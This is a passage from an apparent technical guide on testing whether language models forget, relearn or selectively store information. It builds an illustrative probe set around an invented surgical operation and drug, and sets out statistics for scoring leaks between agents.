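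Forgotten content can return even when the new training material doesn't contain it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked with models that no longer gave the names of forgotten TOFU authors. After brief training on similarly worded questions about other authors, the models gave the forgotten names again. Training on other facts about the forgotten authors had less effect, and in one case none, so the wording of the new material mattered more than its subject. The researchers counted only exact full names, which are hard to guess, so the training probably hadn't taught the models the answers. The clinic's transcripts all look alike, so the same could happen there. If the clinic's agent stores updates in its weights, the tester should repeat old ignore probes after each new batch of transcripts, even when the batch doesn't mention painkillers.

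Feng and colleagues argue that tests like these can also make unlearning look worse than it is, because extra training or an elaborate prompt may supply the information being tested. Their result with Phi-1.5 shows that this can happen with TOFU. The best safeguard is to run the same test on the reference and count only the difference, as Lee and colleagues and Dorna and colleagues did.

The format of the questions matters too. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, a specially optimised prompt seemed to restore a model's forgotten knowledge. The model got 53.9% of multiple-choice questions right when its most probable letter counted as its answer, but 26.3% when it had to write its answers out. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found that multiple choice often errs the other way, overstating the success of unlearning because it overlooks what the model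 writes freely.

How fast a model relearns something is better evidence of whether it kept it than a single score. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network that had learned an artificial grammar soon stopped using some of the rules when further training no longer included them. It could still relearn most of them much faster than an untrained network could learn them, so they were still partly there. After much longer training, this advantage disappeared. The simplest rules were an exception, because the network had to undo their suppression and so relearned them more slowly than an untrained network learned them. Fast relearning is therefore a good sign that content has survived, but slow relearning doesn't prove that it is gone.

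*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends also comparing the internals of the unlearned model with those of the reference, to see whether the model has changed as it would have if retrained without the data.

### What the memory model writes

Excluded content is absent from a memory only if the model leaves it out when writing, rather than storing it and ignoring it later. Bennett and colleagues ran three experiments on their memory model to find out how much writing to memory matters.

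In the first, they trained a second model with the same data, settings and random seed, but blocked the training signal from reaching the writing step. This model could learn to use its memory better but got no direct training in what to write. It lost nearly all of the gains over the original MemoryLLM on both the CounterFact benchmark and the user-preference one, mostly on the measures of selectivity. Most of the improvement therefore requires learning what to write. But the full model might have learned to write an excluded fact together with a marker that means "don't use this", and blocking the training signal would remove that ability too.

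The second experiment looked at the memory itself. For each benchmark, Bennett and colleagues made 200 documents with one item to learn (the target) and one to ignore (the distractor). At each layer they calculated the *target alignment*:

alignment = cos(Δ, h_target − h_distractor)

Δ is the average of the 256 vectors that the model writes at that layer, and each h is the model's internal vector at the end of the corresponding item. The cosine is positive if the update points more towards the target than towards the distractor. It was clearly positive from the middle layers onward in the full model, but did not differ significantly from zero in the model with the blocked training signal.

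This shows that the instruction affects what the model writes, but a positive alignment is compatible with a stored distractor. Suppose the target and distractor vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and the update contains 0.9 of the target and 0.3 of the distractor. The alignment is

(0.9 − 0.3) / (√(0.9² + 0.3²) × √2) ≈ 0.45

The measure would be 0.71 if memory held none of the distractor, but it is still well above zero when memory holds a third as much of the distractor as of the target. Averaging could hide even more, since a few of the 256 vectors might hold the excluded fact while the rest point towards the target.

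In the third experiment, Bennett and colleagues replaced one layer of the full model at a time with the same layer from the model with the blocked signal. Replacing any of layers 5 to 14 harmed selectivity but had little effect on accuracy. General damage from the swap would probably have lowered both, so these layers seem to have a particular role in ignoring. The researchers suggest that these layers represent the instruction and that later layers use it to control what goes into memory. That fits the alignment results, but the model uses the same weights for writing and reading, so the swap alone can't show at which step these layers matter.

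Bennett and colleagues report no attempt to recover ignored facts from the memory. A tester could try this by writing many pairs of documents that differ only in an excluded detail, such as whether a patient takes six tablets a day or eight, and having the model process each document with an instruction to ignore doses. They could then train a simple classifier to predict from the new memory vectors which dose each document contained. If it was right much more than half the time on documents it hadn't seen, the excluded dose must have reached the memory. A result near 50% would be weaker evidence that the dose was left out, because a better classifier might still find it.

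## One update worked through: building and scoring a probe set

A clinic wants its agent to use a nurse's call to learn when patients should phone the surgeon, but not to learn the out-of-date painkiller dose mentioned in the same call. This section builds a probe set to test that update. The operation, drug, transcript, protocol, and agents' answers and scores are all invented.

### Choosing content the model can't already know

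New content can come from false facts, invented people or things, or real events from after the model's training data ends.

False facts, like those in CounterFact, test whether an update can replace old knowledge, but contradicting what a model knows may also damage its unrelated knowledge. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and GPT-J on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more. When the new facts were about invented subjects, the models kept most of the original 2,000. When the new facts contradicted what the models knew, they also lost unrelated facts. These models are old, and most of the detailed results come from the smallest, so the effect may be weaker in current models. Still, a test that uses only false facts may make an updating method look more destructive than it is when it only adds information.

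Invented subjects avoid the contradiction, but their answers can be easy to guess. Clemente and colleagues changed "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French" to "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan", which a model could get right by repeating the subject's first name. An invented subject also has no older facts for the update to damage, so the tester has to teach the model a few beforehand.

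Real events are the most realistic choice, but it is hard to know which ones a model has not learned about. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the date at which their accuracy dropped. For GPT-OSS-120B the drop came in September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024 and the model itself gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops almost two years apart, perhaps because Anthropic trained it in stages. It also declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after the second drop. A refusal is therefore a poor baseline answer, because a model may have learned to decline questions about recent events even when it has some information about them.

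*Dated Data* (2024) traces some of these mismatches to web crawls whose contents don't match their dates and to duplicates that developers failed to remove. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the model's release date as the limit, since training can't include anything later, although a system prompt can. Any such set goes out of date. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) set aside puzzles posted from May 2026 onwards, but they were new to only six of its nine models, because the developers of the other three gave June 2026 as their cutoff.

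A question about a recent event may also be answerable from old knowledge. Pęzik and colleagues kept 1,713 of 8,415 candidate questions after removing those with predictable answers, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 65% of 8,950 *Jeopardy!* clues that aired after its cutoff. Most of the facts behind those clues presumably predated the cutoff.

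A higher score after an update doesn't prove that the model learned the event. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes training six models further on newer web text. Five of them then did better on questions about events too recent to appear in that text. One way to check for such general improvement is to give the model a document about something else. *Delta N-gram* (2026) uses 64 news events from late 2025, each with an earlier and a later report. It measures how well a model predicts the later report after storing the earlier one, after storing a report on a different event, and after storing nothing. Only the gain over storing the report on a different event counts as evidence that the model stored this one.

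An invented operation and an invented drug are the best choice for the clinic. The transcripts contain little news that can be dated, and a false rule about a real operation could harm someone if the test agent ever reached patients.

### One transcript, two instructions

The operation is the Harwick repair and the drug is velmorane, a painkiller. A tester should search for such names first to make sure nobody uses them.

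The agent has already had 11 updates. The latest was a protocol that said patients stay in hospital for two nights after a Harwick repair and then take 25 mg of velmorane at a time. Update 12 is the transcript, in which the nurse tells a patient recovering from a Harwick repair to:

- call the surgeon if their temperature reaches 38.7°C
- take 40 mg of velmorane at a time

Both statements are about the same operation, so the agent can't pass by learning or ignoring everything about it. The tester pairs the transcript with two opposite instructions:

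- Instruction A: "Learn when patients should call the surgeon. Ignore drug doses."
- Instruction B: "Learn the drug doses. Ignore when patients should call the surgeon."

The tester then makes five copies of the agent as it was after update 11 and treats each one differently:

| Copy | Document | Instruction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | Baseline answers |
| 2 | Full transcript | A | The update the clinic wants |
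| 3 | Full transcript | B | Catches an agent that disregards the instruction |
| 4 | Transcript without the dose | A | Reference for copy 2 |
| 5 | Transcript without the temperature | B | Reference for copy 3 |

In copies 4 and 5, a harmless sentence of similar length replaces the missing one. The tester should run the probes on throwaway copies, because an agent that stores its conversations might otherwise learn from the questions.

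### Twelve probes

Before the update, the agent gives 38.0°C as the temperature for calling the surgeon after a Harwick repair, which is presumably its guess for any operation. It gives the same temperature for postponing a flu vaccination. It correctly recalls the 25 mg dose and the two nights in hospital. These baseline answers determine how the agent should answer the control probes.

Each question has a reworded twin and a negated one:

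| | Probe | Right answer under A | Right answer under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At what temperature should a patient call the surgeon after a Harwick repair? | 38.7°C | 38.0°C |
| 2 | I had a Harwick repair on Monday. How high can my temperature go before I ring the surgeon? | 38.7°C | 38.0°C |
| 3 | True or false: a patient with a temperature of 38.4°C after a Harwick repair does not need to call the surgeon about it. | True | False |
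| 4 | How much velmorane should a patient take at a time after a Harwick repair? | 25 mg | 40 mg |
| 5 | I'm home after my Harwick repair. What's my velmorane dose? | 25 mg | 40 mg |
| 6 | True or false: the velmorane dose after a Harwick repair is not 25 mg. | False | True |
| 7 | At what temperature does the clinic postpone a flu vaccination? | 38.0°C | 38.0°C |
| 8 | My son has a fever. How high is too high for his flu jab? | 38.0°C | 38.0°C |
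| 9 | True or false: the clinic does not postpone a flu vaccination at 38.4°C. | False | False |
| 10 | How many nights do patients stay in hospital after a Harwick repair? | Two | Two |
| 11 | When can I go home after my Harwick repair? | After two nights | After two nights |
| 12 | True or false: patients do not stay three nights after a Harwick repair. | True | True |

Under instruction A, probes 1–3 are positive probes and probes 4–6 are ignore probes. Under instruction B, the two groups swap roles. Probes 7–9 are neighbour probes, and probes 10–12 are retention probes from update 11. Under either instruction, two of the true-or-false statements are true and two are false, so an agent that always answers "true" gets half of them right.

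Probe 3 uses a temperature of 38.4°C, which lies between the old threshold and the new one. The agent therefore has to apply the right threshold to answer correctly, which tests more than adding "not" would. A larger set would also need neighbour probes for the dose, such as one asking for the dose of a different painkiller after the same operation.

The tester repeats all twelve probes after updates 13, 15, 22 and 37, which are 1, 3, 10 and 25 updates after the transcript. Before each repeat, someone has to check whether a later document has legitimately changed an answer. Instruction B already makes such a change by replacing the 25 mg dose from update 11.

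### Scoring three agents

Here are the results for three imaginary agents. The first learns nothing from the transcript, the second absorbs everything in it, and the third follows the instruction.

| Probes | Learns nothing | Absorbs everything | Follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (1–3), instruction A | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Dose (4–6), instruction A | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
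| Temperature (1–3), instruction B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Dose (4–6), instruction B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Neighbour (7–9), both instructions | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Retention (10–12), both instructions | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Total | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The agent that learns nothing and the agent that absorbs everything both score 75% in total, although the first would never pass on the nurse's rule and the second would give patients the wrong dose. Only probes 1–6 distinguish the three agents. The neighbour and retention probes test for other failures, such as applying 38.7°C to vaccinations.

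Instruction B also exposes the milligram shortcut. An agent that always learns temperatures and never doses gets all 12 probes right under A but only 6 under B.

The trimmed transcripts help with answers that are neither the baseline nor an obvious leak. Suppose the agent answers probe 4 with 30 mg under instruction A. If copy 4, which never received the nurse's dose, also answers 30 mg, something else in the transcript caused the change. If copy 4 answers 25 mg, the excluded 40 mg may have raised the agent's answer, and a tester who searched only for "40 mg" would miss it. A single case could be chance, so the tester should repeat both runs.

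### How many probes are enough?

A perfect score on one transcript is weak evidence, because the agent might leak on the next one. If an agent leaks with probability p on each ignore probe, and the probes are independent, its chance of passing n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

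*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this *rule of three* for drug trials with no observed side effects when n is above 30. With no leaks in 60 probes, the true leak rate could still be as high as 5%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the clinic needs 300 probes without a leak.

Comparing two agents takes more. *Statistical primer* gives this approximate formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

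n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, Bhandari, Petrisor and Schemitsch (2007) work through a trial in which 5% of one group and 10% of the other need a second operation, and get 433 patients per group. To tell a leak rate of 5% from one of 10%, the clinic would likewise need about 430 ignore probes per agent, and to tell 5% from 6% it would need about 8,200 per agent.

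These numbers are for two separate groups. Two agents can answer the same probes, which usually makes the comparison more sensitive because some probes are hard for both. In this invented example, agent X leaks on 21 of 430 ignore probes and agent Y on 42:

| | Y passes | Y leaks |
|---|---|---|
| X passes | 380 | 29 |
| X leaks | 8 | 13 |

The *McNemar test* uses only the 37 probes on which the agents differ. If they were equally prone to leaking, these should split about evenly, but Y alone leaked on 29 and X alone on 8. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this version of the test, where b and c are the two counts:

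χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (21 − 1)² / 37 ≈ 10.8

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would have given a figure of about six in a thousand. When fewer than 20 probes differ, *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to a version of the test called mid-p, which calculates the chance directly from coin-toss probabilities. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that it performs well.

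The test covers only the two trained models being compared. On the user-preference benchmark, Bennett and colleagues used it to compare the shares of baseline answers that their memory model and prompt model preserved, and found no significant difference (p = 0.63). Another training run of either model could give a different result, so a tester who wants to compare training methods has to repeat the training.

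### Why probes from one transcript count for less

All these calculations assume independent probes, but probes about the same transcript aren't independent. An agent that misreads the instruction once will probably leak on every dose question about that call.

Suppose the 430 probes in the example came from 86 transcripts, with five probes each. Y's 29 extra leaks might all come from six transcripts and X's eight from two others. Counted by transcript, the split is only six to two, and the mid-p version of the test gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is no longer strong evidence that Y leaks more.

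This happens in real benchmarks too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the standard error, a measure of how far chance might move a score, for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while grouping them by passage gave 1.34. Because the error was about three times as large, the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, with fewer questions per passage, grouping raised the error by only 10%.

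For two agents and n probes, let d be the difference between the agents' scores on one probe and d̄ the average difference. Miller's formula adds up the deviations within each transcript before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over transcripts of [Σ (d − d̄)]² )

If one agent does worse on all five probes from a transcript, those deviations add up before they are squared and make the error larger. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for paired and grouped comparisons like this. Another method is to resample the data many times and see how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together. For the clinic, the unit to resample is the transcript with all its probes.

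The simplest solution is to write many transcripts and use one ignore probe from each for the main comparison. The reworded and negated twins still help explain failures, but they add little to the effective sample size. Asking the same question ten times also adds little, although it reduces the noise from an agent that words its answers differently each time. Miller advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to remove that noise, because this changes the behaviour under test.

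An agent that processes transcripts in sequence stores them all in one memory, so one damaging update can spoil its answers about many of them. Long-stream tests therefore need several independent streams. It also helps to run the same agent twice on the same update and compare the results as if they came from two agents. If the test often finds a difference between the runs, something is wrong with the test.

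### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to tell which failures the test could have caught. Here is how the clinic might report on agent X, again with invented figures. In this example, each of the 430 ignore probes comes from a different transcript.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Each score separately, with its standard error | Positive 90.0% (1.4), ignore 95.1% (1.0), neighbour 97.0% (0.8), retention 80.0% (1.9) |
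| Number of probes and documents | 430 probes of each kind, one of each kind per transcript |
| Baseline | The same agent's answers immediately before each update |
| Filters | Dropped 52 of 482 transcripts because the agent already gave the nurse's dose before the update, and reported those answers separately |
| Lag | Positive, ignore and neighbour probes right after the update, retention probes 10 updates later |
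| Scoring method | The agent wrote freely and stopped by itself, a second model judged the answers, and two people checked 200 of them |

Pohl and colleagues found that changing the scoring method can change which updating method scores best. The tester should also publish the probes and each answer, so others can apply a different filter or group the results by transcript.
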